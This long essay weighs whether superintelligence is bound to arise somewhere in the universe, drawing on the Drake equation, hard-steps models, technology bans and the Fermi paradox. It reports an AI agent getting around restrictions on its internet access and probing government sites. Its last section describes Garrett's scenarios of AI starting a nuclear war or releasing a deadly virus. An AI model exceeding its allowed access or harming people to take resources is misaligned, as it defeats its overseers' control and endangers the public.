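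Even at Mayr's figure of one civilisation per 50 billion species, Earth could produce several more. He assumed that 30 million species are alive at a time and that each lasts about 100,000 years. At that rate, 300 billion new species would evolve over the next billion years, and about six of them, on average, would found civilisations.

That calculation is no more reliable than Mayr's, because both estimate a rate from the one success that humans were bound to observe. Sagan made a similar point. Mayr's figure of one in 50 billion proves nothing unless it is fair to generalise from Earth, and in that case planets with life produce technology well within the lifetime of their stars.

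### What a species needs besides a brain

An intelligent animal also needs a way to handle objects, a way to learn from others, and fire or some other source of heat to work metal. An animal that uses fire must live on land at least part of the time.

| Animal | Handling objects | Learning from others | Fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Hands | Yes, with local traditions of tool use | Lives on land but does not make fire |
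| Elephant | Trunk | Yes, in long-lived family groups | Lives on land but does not make fire |
| Crow | Beak and feet | Yes | Lives on land but does not make fire |
| Dolphin | Only its mouth | Yes | Impossible under water |
| Octopus | Eight arms | Very little | Impossible under water |

Octopuses can handle objects well with their arms, but most live alone for only a year or two, and the mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, so a young octopus has nobody to teach it. Dolphins have rich social lives but no limbs that can grip.

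None of these obstacles has to be permanent. Primates evolved grasping hands for climbing trees long before anyone made a stone axe, and another lineage could also acquire a useful limb for a reason unrelated to toolmaking. Mayr cites a suggestion that human brains could grow large only after our ancestors stopped climbing, which left mothers' arms free to carry helpless babies. If technology requires this many unrelated traits in the same lineage, it could be rare even though each trait is common.

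Whether enough time remains depends on what survives. Humans evolved from small mammals in the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, and a billion years is fifteen times as long. If only simple sea animals survived, evolution might need another 500 million years or more. If only microbes survived, there would probably not be enough time. In Popular Science's *New theory ups the odds that intelligent aliens exist*, Mills said that another technological society might follow us if we died out. His model makes this plausible but does not estimate how often it would happen.

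### Whether it has happened before

If technological species evolve easily, one might have lived on Earth before humans. In *The Silurian hypothesis*, Schmidt and Frank (2018) ask whether the geological record would show evidence of such a species, though they strongly doubt that one existed.

Buildings and machines would be unlikely to survive. The oldest large area of exposed land surface, in the Negev Desert, is only about 1.8 million years old, and hardly any ocean floor is older than 170 million years. Cities cover less than 1% of Earth's surface today. Few animals become fossils, and palaeontologists have only a few thousand nearly complete skeletons from the more than 150 million years when dinosaurs lived. Schmidt and Frank conclude that people would probably find no objects or bodies from a civilisation more than about 4 million years old.

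Chemical traces would last longer. Coal and oil come from living things, which contain less of the isotope carbon-13 than other sources of carbon. Burning these fuels lowers the share of carbon-13 in the air and sea, and eventually in rock. Industry also adds metals to sediment, fertilisers change its nitrogen, and plastics might survive in it for a very long time. A nuclear war could leave plutonium-244, which has a half-life of 81 million years. These traces would form a layer only a few centimetres thick.

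Natural events leave similar layers. About 56 million years ago, during the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, a huge release of carbon warmed Earth by 5 to 7°C. Nearly all the changes geologists have found from that event resemble those humans are causing, in direction and roughly in size. Volcanic activity probably caused the release, and Schmidt and Frank warn against attributing such events to a lost civilisation without positive evidence. Plastics or plutonium would be much more distinctive, but another civilisation might not have made either, and one that ran on sunlight might have left almost no trace.

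The lack of evidence for an earlier industrial civilisation is therefore only weak evidence that none existed. If there was a 1% chance that one existed, and a 10% chance that geologists would have noticed it by now, their failure to notice one lowers the 1% only to 0.9%. Fossils and coal give better reasons for doubt. No known fossil from before our own lineage has a brain nearly as large as ours relative to its body, and early miners found plenty of coal near the surface. The coal is evidence mainly against a recent civilisation, because erosion and the movement of the crust keep exposing new deposits.

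### How independent the attempts are

Later attempts on Earth would share many of the conditions of the first. Whether they could succeed depends on what had stopped present-day humans.

| What stopped present-day humans | Rebuilt society | Altered descendants | New species |
|---|---|---|---|
| A war or other accident | Could succeed | Could succeed | Could succeed |
| A limit of human biology | Would fail | Might succeed | Might succeed |
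| A shortage of easily mined fuel | Would probably struggle | Would probably struggle | Might succeed |
| The end of complex life on Earth | Would fail | Would fail | Would fail |
| A universal limit | Would fail | Would fail | Would fail |

A new species might escape the fuel shortage because it could appear tens of millions of years later. Schmidt and Frank note that the oceans have often lost oxygen after releases of carbon. Dead organisms then pile up on the sea floor without decaying, and some eventually turn into oil and gas. The carbon released by one industrial civilisation could therefore help to form fuel for another long after the first has ended.

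All animals on Earth also share the same biochemistry, and humans, elephants, crows and octopuses all inherited neurons from an early common ancestor. Octopuses and humans evolved intelligence separately, but both started with neurons, so they are two examples of intelligence evolving from neurons and only one of neurons evolving. Crows and humans have even more in common. This shared inheritance hardly affects the claim about Earth, because a later technological species here would almost certainly descend from an animal that already had neurons. On another planet, life would have to evolve its own equivalent, and we can't infer from octopuses and crows how often that happens.

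## Whether technological civilisations would go on to build advanced AI

A species with computers might survive for a long time and still never build superintelligence. It might not want to, or it might forbid anyone to try. People who expect somebody to build it anyway often rely on a general view of technology that Bostrom calls the technological completion conjecture.

### The technological completion conjecture

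Bostrom conjectures that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". The conjecture does not apply to a civilisation that dies out or stops doing research.

His reason is that general progress makes neglected technologies easier. Even if nobody funds research into some capability, scientists may reach it indirectly while working on something else, or better instruments and theories may make the direct route so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed". Funding decisions would then affect when people obtain a capability, but not whether they do.

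Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve, however long people try. This would happen if builders' gains in machine design shrank too quickly. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, while research continues in other fields. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be an example. The conjecture therefore cannot be used to show that such a ban would fail, because a successful ban would refute it.

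A civilisation could also learn how to build superintelligence and not build it. For decades, Japan has had the materials and expertise to make nuclear weapons, but it has not made any. The gap between knowing how to build something and building it is narrower for AI, because engineers may be unable to tell whether a design works without building it.

The conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular machines. A civilisation that redesigned its members' brains to think far better could satisfy the conjecture without ever building advanced AI.

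### Dick's postbiological universe

In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), the historian of astronomy Steven Dick argues that most intelligence in the universe is probably postbiological, meaning that it runs on machines rather than living tissue. His argument starts from the possible age of civilisations. The oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence took 5 billion years to evolve, as on Earth, the first civilisations could be 7.5 billion years old. Those in our galaxy could be 4 to 5 billion years old.

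No one knows whether any civilisation has lasted that long. Human civilisation shows only that one can survive about 100 years after inventing radio. Dick cites estimates that an impact large enough to bring down civilisation happens about every 300,000 years, but he thinks a civilisation that learned to deflect asteroids or settled in space might last for billions of years.

His last premise is that culture changes much faster than biology. He expects a civilisation to become postbiological within about 1,000 years of inventing computers, perhaps after a period of human-machine hybrids. If the biological stage lasts a thousand years and the machine stage a billion, only one civilisation in a million is biological at any given time.

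The ratio of machine to biological civilisations depends almost entirely on how long the machines last. If the machine stage lasted 9,000 years on average, one civilisation in ten would be biological. An article in the Deccan Herald also suggests that the electronic descendants of civilisations could last a billion years, but neither source gives evidence that they do. The cosmic claim needs much less than Dick's conclusion, since it requires only that one civilisation survive its first thousand years or so with computers and then build something more intelligent than humans.

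### Testing the Intelligence Principle

Dick expects civilisations to build such machines because he thinks that the drive to maintain and improve knowledge and intelligence is the main force in cultural evolution, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". He calls this the Intelligence Principle. He admits that there is no widely accepted theory of cultural evolution, so he has to extrapolate from current trends on Earth.

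Taken literally, the principle is false of humans. Farmers have known for thousands of years how to breed animals for chosen traits, but no society has sustained a programme to breed people for intelligence. Iodised salt prevents a common cause of intellectual disability and costs very little. Switzerland introduced it in 1922, but most of the world's households still did not use it in 1990. Its use has since spread widely, so the example fits a weaker principle, that people eventually adopt improvements they find cheap and acceptable.

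Dick's examples, such as better education and information, mostly concern knowledge, which people clearly do accumulate. But by his own account, the capacity of the human brain has not changed in 100,000 years, so there is no record of how a species behaves once it can greatly increase its own intelligence or build something that surpasses it.

His better argument is that a society that passes up greater intelligence does so "at its own peril", because its competitors will overtake it. This can hold even if some societies do not want more intelligence, but only if they have competitors, and a planet with a single government might have none.

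Dick concedes that enthusiasts for machine intelligence may underestimate moral objections to it. He says the abortion controversy in the United States is minor compared with what people might feel about their species being replaced. He replies that such objections may lose their force over time "as the Intelligence Principle asserts itself". But this defends the principle by assuming it, since the principle is false if moral objections can permanently hold back the pursuit of intelligence.

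### Whether civilisations might turn back

*Permanence*, a paper by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, examines a hypothesis from a 2002 novel by Karl Schroeder that intelligence is a temporary adaptation, which natural selection keeps only as long as it helps a species survive. One of Schroeder's characters compares humans with crocodiles. People could live in a swamp with enough equipment, but over thousands or millions of years a war or a system failure would eventually break up the society that maintained the equipment. The crocodiles would then take over again, because they only need to swim and eat.

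In his later paper *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), Ćirković criticises the hypothesis for assuming that evolution will always work as it has so far, which he regards as a form of inductivist fallacy. The same criticism applies to Dick, who extrapolates from the last few centuries of human culture.

Ćirković also doubts that machine minds are the last stage. In *Post-postbiological evolution?* (2018), he argues that in many scenarios postbiological civilisations would merge back into the living universe until nobody could distinguish the products of their culture from the natural environment. The astrobiologist Caleb Scharf, quoted by Afflictor, suggests that a civilisation might turn away from "machine fantasies" and return to a quieter organic existence.

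A reversal counts against the cosmic claim only if it comes before a civilisation builds superintelligence. In Schroeder's account, civilisations return to a life without technology much more slowly than they develop technology, so they would have plenty of time to build advanced AI first. An early change of mind, such as the one Scharf describes, could prevent a civilisation from ever building it.

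### Competition and falling costs

A civilisation with many independent groups is less likely to abstain from building advanced AI than one with a single government. If 200 states could each build superintelligence, and each had an independent 99% chance of deciding against it, the chance that all of them would abstain would be 0.99^200, or about 13%.

States do not decide independently, though. Each may build advanced AI because it expects its rivals to, and if so, a treaty that all of them can verify might change every decision at once. The incentive also depends on whether states believe they could control the machine, since being first is an advantage only if the winner can. A government convinced that superintelligence would kill its builders would see nothing to gain from winning the race, but one that underestimated the danger might still go ahead.

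Falling costs increase the number of groups that could build advanced AI. If a project costs $10 billion today and the cost falls tenfold every seven years, it will cost $10,000 in 42 years. A government could monitor a few large data centres much more easily than every household. But costs fall because people keep improving chips and algorithms, so a civilisation could slow the decline by restricting that work too.

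### Evidence from independent inventions

If an invention depends on one gifted person, a civilisation might miss it by chance. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell, for example, filed his telephone patent only hours before Elisha Gray got to the patent office. The paper concludes that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place.

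According to INSEAD Knowledge, later critics said the list was imprecise about what counts as the same idea. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, says such lists show only that independent discovery is possible, because they leave out discoveries that just one person made. He estimates from surveys and databases of scientific papers that about 2% to 3% of discoveries are also made by someone else at about the same time. If someone abandoned an idea and others had a 2% to 3% chance of publishing it each year, there would be a 54% to 67% chance that nobody published it within 20 years.

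More people independently attempt important inventions than minor ones. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* examines about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970. In 105 cases, several people had described a workable idea or made a serious attempt, and in 72, several had succeeded or come close. Potter had to judge which efforts were independent. Clancy suggests that if an important idea has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, the chance that nobody rediscovers it within 20 years is 12%.

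Over longer periods, it matters less whether rediscovery is rare or common. About 0.02% of US patent applications led to a formal dispute between rival inventors. Even if the yearly chance of rediscovering an idea were only 0.02%, the chance of missing it for 20,000 years would be 2%, provided people kept looking and the yearly chance did not fall.

But inventors in the same society draw on the same knowledge. Bell and Gray both worked on the telegraph before they worked on the telephone. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* argues that discoveries become inevitable only when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are working on the problem. A civilisation on another planet might not meet those conditions.

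Clancy gives examples of scientific communities that diverged when they lost contact. During the First World War, scientists in the Allied countries and in the Central Powers published on increasingly different subjects. In the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians solved problems that remained unsolved in the United States for decades. One American had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on similar problems. Clancy concludes that the broad course of science and technology is robust, but the details are not.

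Societies that developed separately are the closest thing on Earth to separate civilisations. Kevin Kelly's essay *Progression of the Inevitable* argues that ancient continents with little or no contact developed technologies in much the same order. In his book, Kelly (2010) suggests that a rerun of history would produce very similar inventions in a similar sequence. Evidence from the Americas partly supports him. People there independently developed farming, cities and writing, but they never smelted iron. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but, as far as anyone knows, never built carts, which they had no large animals to pull.

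There is good evidence that different societies invented farming independently, and that people within industrial societies independently invented the same machines. There is no comparable evidence for the step from farming to industry, because industry began only once. A civilisation with computers has already taken that step, and AI would probably attract many researchers there because its uses are easy to foresee.

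### Technologies that people gave up

Japanese armies of the late sixteenth century used guns in large numbers. After the Tokugawa shoguns unified the country, they tightly controlled gunmaking, and it dwindled for more than two centuries. Japan had few foreign wars during that time and no internal rival strong enough to challenge the government. When American warships arrived in 1853, the Japanese saw how far behind they were and rearmed within a few decades.

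Some attempts at restraint have failed because people cheated. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, despite a broad scientific consensus against doing this yet. A Chinese court sent him to prison, but he had already shown that one small team could ignore the consensus.

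The international agreement to phase out CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, has worked much better. Manufacturers had substitutes that did nearly the same job. Superintelligence might have no harmless substitute, since much of the danger comes from the same abilities that make it useful.

These cases are a biased sample, because inventions that arrived despite opposition are well known, while a technology that people never pursued may not even have a name. The cases also cover a few centuries at most, and a ban on superintelligence would have to last much longer.

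### Stopping short without a ban

War, disease or an earlier AI system could destroy a civilisation before it built superintelligence. Bostrom reports two estimates of the danger to humanity. The philosopher John Leslie gives humans a 70% chance of surviving the next five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees gives civilisation no better than a 50% chance of surviving this one. Bostrom warns that people who think the risks are severe may be more likely to write books about them. If the chance of surviving each of five centuries were 50%, the chance of surviving them all would be about 3%. Even that would reduce the number of successful civilisations by only a factor of about 30, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how often technological species evolve.

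Instead of dying out, a civilisation might collapse and recover repeatedly. Bostrom thinks this is unlikely to go on forever, because whatever caused the collapses would have to stop every recovery from going further without ever killing everyone. If each cycle had a 1% chance of ending in superintelligence or extinction, the chance of the pattern lasting more than 500 cycles would be less than 1%. At about 5,000 years for each recovery, 500 cycles would take about 2.5 million years.

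The pattern could last if the chance of breaking out fell quickly enough. If each industrial society used up resources that the next one needed, the chance might halve with every cycle. Starting from 1%, the total chance of ever breaking out would then be at most 2% (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on).

Technology might also reach a permanent plateau. Bostrom argues that difficulty alone would only slow progress if people could divide the work into manageable steps. The obstacle would have to be a complex machine that fails if any part is wrong and that nobody can build by trial and error or test in pieces. Similar barriers would also have to block every technology able to transform human life, including biotechnology, and he finds this unlikely. That point is weaker for superintelligence, because a barrier to AI alone would be enough to prevent it. But machine learning works by trial and error,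 so it does not look like the kind of technology he describes.

On some planets, a lack of oxygen could keep intelligent species from developing electronics. According to Mills and colleagues, an open fire needs air with about 18% oxygen, compared with 21% on Earth today. A species that breathed air with less oxygen might make stone tools and tell stories but never smelt metal. Bellows would not help much, since they blow in more of the same air, and equipment that concentrates oxygen is hard to make without metal. Lava or focused sunlight might supply the heat instead, though neither is as easy to use as a wood fire.

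Lack of materials could stop a species too. Chipmakers on Earth will not run out of silicon, the second most common element in the planet's crust, but inhabitants of a planet covered by deep ocean could not easily mine anything. These obstacles depend on the planet, so they make technological civilisations rarer but do not rule them out everywhere.

### How long a prohibition could last

Bostrom lists what deliberately halting technological development would require. Enough people would have to turn against development. A ban would have to cover every country and every underground group, and last for at least tens of thousands of years. Enforcing it also could not transform the human condition, as worldwide surveillance or mind control might. A ban on superintelligence alone could succeed even if enforcing it transformed the human condition, but its enforcers would face a similar problem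 if they needed very capable AI to watch everyone.

Let q be the chance each year that the ban fails, meaning that someone builds superintelligence despite it. If q stays the same, the chance that the ban lasts T years is

(1 − q)^T.

| Yearly chance of failure, q | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years | Lasts 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
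| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

A ban on advanced AI with one chance in a thousand of failing each year would probably outlast everyone now alive, but it would be almost certain to fail within 10,000 years. For the ban to have an even chance of lasting a billion years, its yearly risk of failure would have to be below about one in 1.4 billion. It would not have to last that long if the civilisation died out first.

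The ban could last indefinitely if the yearly chance of failure kept falling. If q₁ is the chance in the first year, q₂ in the second and so on, and all of them are small, the chance that the ban never fails is about

e^−(q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + …).

A ban on advanced AI has some chance of lasting forever only if the yearly chances of it failing add up to a finite total. Suppose the yearly chance starts at 1% and halves every century. The first century adds 1 to the total and the second adds a half, so most of the danger comes early. The total approaches 2, which gives the ban about a 13% chance of lasting forever. If the yearly chance starts at 0.1% instead, the total approaches 0.2 and the ban has an 82% chance.

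The chance would fall like this only if enforcement improved faster than building advanced AI became easier. Bostrom's argument about neglected technologies implies the opposite by default, since every general advance in science would make the ban easier to break. A civilisation could prevent that by limiting research into computing as well. It would also have to pass on its reasons for the ban to people who had never seen the danger, or build institutions that worked without their agreement.

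An argument Ćirković makes against Schroeder also applies here. Any one safety mechanism will eventually fail, but a civilisation could back it up with others, each taking over when the previous ones fail, and keep rebuilding them. If six independent safeguards each had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and people repaired them annually, all six would fail in the same year only once in a trillion years on average.

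Real safeguards would share weaknesses. For example, a government that wanted superintelligence could take power in a revolution and dismantle all six. If the chance of this were one in 100,000 each year, the ban would have less than a 0.01% chance of lasting a million years, however many safeguards there were. A permanent ban is therefore possible only in a society where such upheavals become steadily rarer.

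The cosmic claim holds if a ban on superintelligence fails in even one civilisation. Many wise species might accept a sound argument against building it, but preventing it everywhere would require every species to accept that argument and to keep accepting it.

### Human restraint in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Even if every government adopted the ban, they could still allow development once those conditions were met.

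AI companies did pause some of their work in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training that August, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September, the company paused further training of its most capable models after an AI agent got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

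Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although his company had delayed a model. The Associated Press reported that month that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

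Competition had already weakened one earlier commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

These events show that companies can stop for a few weeks even while competing, particularly after something has gone wrong, but they give very little evidence about whether a civilisation could stop for a thousand years.

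The human case is weak evidence about other civilisations. Suppose someone starts by treating every possible fraction of long-lived civilisations that build superintelligence, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. If humans then built it, and were a fair sample, the fraction would have a 95% chance of lying between 16% and 99%. Humans have not built it yet, and they may not be a fair sample. They are primates divided into rival states, and a species that lived in one large colony might feel much less pressure to compete. But any species that has reached electronics must have spent a long time developing new technology, so it is more likely than a randomly chosen intelligent species to keep doing so.

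## How many attempts the universe offers and what its silence shows

If evolution rarely produces a technological species, and only some of those species build superintelligence, the claim that superintelligence is inevitable on cosmic timescales depends on how many planets could produce such a species.

### Counting the planets

Frank and Sullivan estimate the number of planets in the habitable zone, the range of distances from a star at which water on the surface could be liquid. They assume 2 × 10^22 stars in the observable universe and, based on surveys of planets around other stars, about 0.2 such planets per star. That gives 4 × 10^21 habitable-zone planets in the observable universe and 6 × 10^10 in our galaxy. A planet at the right distance may still lack water or air. Even if only one in a million were suitable, the observable universe would have 4 × 10^15 of them.

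Most of the universe's chances to produce advanced AI may still be to come. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) notes that only about 8% of the gas between the stars has turned into stars so far. About 95% of stars also outlast the Sun, and some last 20 trillion years, roughly 2,000 times as long.

In the hard-steps model, extra time matters far more than extra planets, because the chance of completing n hard steps grows as the nth power of the time available. Suppose there are four steps, each of which takes on average a million times as long as Earth stays habitable. A planet like Earth has one chance in 2.4 × 10^25 of completing them, but a planet that stayed habitable a thousand times as long would have one in 2.4 × 10^13. If there were 4 × 10^21 planets with the shorter lifetime, almost certainly none would complete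 the steps, but more than a hundred million would if they all had the longer one.

Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. But nobody knows whether small, long-lived stars have habitable planets. Such planets have to orbit so close to their star that one side may always face it and flares may strip away their air. Hanson and colleagues reply that most such problems would hardly matter on a world covered by ocean. But an ocean helps technology less than it helps life, since an underwater species would struggle to work metal.

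### The chance below which humans would be alone

Frank and Sullivan write the number of technological species that have ever arisen as

A = N × f,

where N is the number of habitable-zone planets and f is the chance that one of them ever produces a technological species. They ask how small f would have to be for humans to be the only one. They set A to 0.01, which means that if the history of the universe ran 100 times, a technological species would appear in only one run. Then

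f = 0.01 / (4 × 10^21) = 2.5 × 10^-24.

If the chance per planet is below this threshold, humans are probably the only technological species so far. For our galaxy, setting A to 1 gives a threshold of one in 60 billion.

Biology determines f, which could be far below the threshold that Frank and Sullivan describe as a limit on how pessimistic anyone can be. They calculated the threshold by dividing a number they had chosen by the number of planets, without using any facts about biology. The fossil record cannot show whether f is above or below the threshold, because it fits both four very hard steps, which could put f below, and three, which could put it well above.

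Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, try to derive a lower limit on n, the expected number of communicating civilisations in the observable universe, by treating humanity as a data point. The chance of at least one such civilisation is 1 − e^−n. This is at least 5% only if n is at least 0.051, so they reject smaller values with 95% confidence. They follow Daniel Whitmire, who compares the existence of life on Earth to a run of heads from a coin. The run is evidence that the coin is biased, even though we already know it happened.

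The coin comparison does not remove the selection effect, because someone watching a coin would be there to see either heads or tails, but nobody would be there to see a universe without observers. The limit therefore holds only if the universe is not much larger than the part we can see, and cosmologists have found no sign of an edge. In a much larger universe, there would be observers somewhere however small f is.

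### If the universe is infinite

If the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many independent sites, each with at least some fixed chance above zero of producing superintelligence, then with probability one some site will produce it. The cosmic claim would then be true unless some limit makes success impossible everywhere.

We learn very little from this, because the same reasoning applies to anything that physics permits, including a planet where every coin ever tossed has landed heads. The reasoning also doesn't imply that anyone will ever encounter a superintelligence. If intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the nearest other civilisation is typically more than 10^326 times as far away as the edge of the observable universe. The cosmic claim is useful for judging how easy superintelligence is to produce only if it concerns a finite region, such as the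 part of the universe we can see.

### Replacing guesses with distributions

The Drake equation estimates the number of civilisations in our galaxy that humans could now detect:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L.

Published estimates of N, the number of civilisations in our galaxy, range from 0.0003 to 100 million. Sandberg and colleagues object that most of these estimates multiply a single guess for each factor, which treats every guess as certain. They first instead draw each factor at random from published values. The median result is an optimistic 100 civilisations, but 30% of the results are below one civilisation per galaxy, and 10% are low enough to leave humans alone in the observable universe.

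They then choose their own ranges, based on what scientists know about each factor.

| Factor | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| R* | Stars that form in the galaxy each year | 1 to 100 |
| f_p | Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| n_e | Habitable planets for each star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| f_l | Share of those planets where life begins | Almost 0 to 1 |
| f_i | Share of those where intelligence evolves | 0.001 to 1 |
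| f_c | Share of those that humans could detect | 0.01 to 1 |
| L | Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

With these ranges, the mean number of civilisations is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. Humans have a 52% probability of being alone in the galaxy and a 38% probability of being alone in the observable universe.

The 38% result for the observable universe depends mostly on f_l. Sandberg and colleagues suppose that life would start about once on a typical habitable planet, but they let this rate vary by a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. That alone gives a 34% chance that life starts on fewer than one planet in 10^21. They justify the wide range by noting that the odds of assembling a working molecule by accident can fall exponentially with its size, so moderate uncertainty about the size makes the odds enormously uncertain. The wide range is reasonable,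 but the 38% reflects how little anyone knows about the origin of life, and a good theory of it could move the figure close to zero or one.

Baak and Snoek got 26% when they repeated the calculation, and 2.4% after applying their lower limit. The 2.4% figure applies only if one accepts that limit.

These figures cover only civilisations that are detectable now. Including all that have ever existed would raise the expected number by up to eight orders of magnitude (a factor of 100 million), which is small compared with the uncertainty about how often life arises.

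### The argument from silence

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues, "Where are they?" He was puzzled that no aliens had visibly arrived, even though the galaxy has so many stars. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) estimates that a civilisation would need 1 to 100 million years to spread across the galaxy, whose disk is about 10 billion years old.

Superintelligence makes the puzzle harder because a machine could switch itself off for the journey and build copies of itself on arrival, while living travellers would need food and air for many generations. At 1% of the speed of light, probes could cross the galaxy's 100,000 light years in 10 million years. Starting from one probe, 38 doublings would produce nearly as many probes as the galaxy has stars. In 1998 Hanson thought self-copying probes weighing less than a kilogram might be possible within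 a few centuries.

If superintelligence had arisen many times near us, at least one would probably have spread and visibly changed the stars it reached. Astronomers see no such changes. So either superintelligence has rarely or never arisen in our part of the universe, or it does not spread visibly.

The argument covers only the places and times from which light has reached us. Astronomers see a galaxy a billion light years away as it was a billion years ago, so they could not yet detect a superintelligence that has appeared there since. They also cannot tell from silence alone whether superintelligence is impossible or nobody was there to build it.

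Sandberg and colleagues calculate how much the universe's silence should raise the probability that humans are alone. The answer depends on which signs of other civilizations one takes to be absent.

| What is missing | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Before counting any silence | 52% | 38% |
| A civilisation at any of 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| A civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
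| A civilisation that uses most of a galaxy's light | 66% | 54% |
| Settlers who have reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Almost all the evidence from the universe's silence comes from the absence of settlers, and failed searches for signals add very little. The last row depends on the assumptions that civilisations able to settle the galaxy would do so and that we would notice.

### Where the filter lies

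Hanson lists nine steps from dead matter to visible expansion: a suitable star system, molecules that copy themselves, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, the present human stage and the expansion itself. The visible universe has about a billion trillion stars, and as far as anyone can tell, none has produced a civilisation that completed all nine steps. At least one step must therefore be very improbable, which Hanson calls the Great Filter.

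Hanson points out that optimism about the early steps conflicts with optimism about the future. If life and intelligence arise easily, civilisations at the human stage must almost never expand. He therefore thinks evidence of aliens would probably be bad news for humans.

Even if only a small part of the filter lay ahead, it would be a serious obstacle. In his blog post *Beware future filters*, Hanson supposes that 10% of the filter, measured in orders of magnitude, is still to come. If the whole filter is 21 orders of magnitude, 2.1 remain, which leaves humans less than a 1% chance of expanding. Humans might fail to expand because they go extinct or because they permanently decide to stay at home.

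Sandberg and colleagues think the filter is probably behind us. When they take the absence of settlers into account, their median for f_l falls from 0.64 to 3 × 10^-38, while their median for L stays at about a million years. But the ranges they assume almost guarantee this result. They allow the probability of life originating to be a hundred or more orders of magnitude below 1, but don't allow f_c to be below 0.01 or L to be below 100 years. They acknowledge that the conclusion could change if f_c were radically uncertain.

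### Civilisations that expand near the speed of light

Hanson and colleagues instead ask why humans appeared so early if most advanced life should appear in the far future. They answer that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe. Any species that evolves independently must do so before then, so it will appear early.

In the model, a "grabby" civilisation spreads in all directions at a constant speed, visibly changes the space it occupies, and stops only when it meets another. The model has three inputs.

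| Input | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| How steeply the chance of a new one rises with time | As the 6th power, plausibly the 3rd to the 12th | The number of hard steps in Earth's history |
| How often they appear | Often enough to make today a typical date for one to begin | The date at which humans appeared |
| How fast they expand | More than half the speed of light | Humans see none in the sky |

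The estimate of speed comes from a selection effect. If grabby civilisations spread slowly, several should look enormous in our sky. If they spread almost as fast as light, their light arrives only shortly before they do, so most places that could see them are already inside their territory. Humans would then see an empty sky until shortly, in cosmic terms, before the first encounter.

In the model, there is roughly one grabby civilisation for every million galaxies. Together they would already control 40% to 50% of the volume of the universe, and each would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Humans or their descendants might meet one of them 200 million to 2 billion years from now. The model does not cover what these civilisations consist of. But a civilisation that can spread between galaxies at such speeds has probably built superintelligence, so on this account the cosmic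 claim may be true, and superintelligence may have arisen many times, even though the sky looks empty.

The explanation depends on whether humans are early. They are not especially early if small stars have no habitable planets and there were only two or three hard steps, as Watson thinks, or none, as Mills and colleagues propose. The model also assumes that humans appeared at a typical time for a grabby civilisation to begin. The figure of one per million galaxies is therefore an estimate of how common such civilisations would be if the explanation is right, not separate evidence that they exist.

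The model gives little hope of finding quiet civilisations. If the chance rises as the 6th power of time, quiet civilisations would have to outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to 1 before we could expect even one other quiet civilisation to have ever lived in our galaxy. The ratio would have to exceed 10 million to 1 for us to expect one there now, even if each lasted a million years.

### Whether AI could be the filter

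In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Michael Garrett suggests that AI could be a filter. He expects civilisations to develop superintelligence well before they can live on more than one planet, so one disaster could end them. Competing groups might put AI in charge of weapons and start a nuclear war too quickly for anyone to stop. Or a superintelligence might release a deadly virus to free up the energy and space its makers used.

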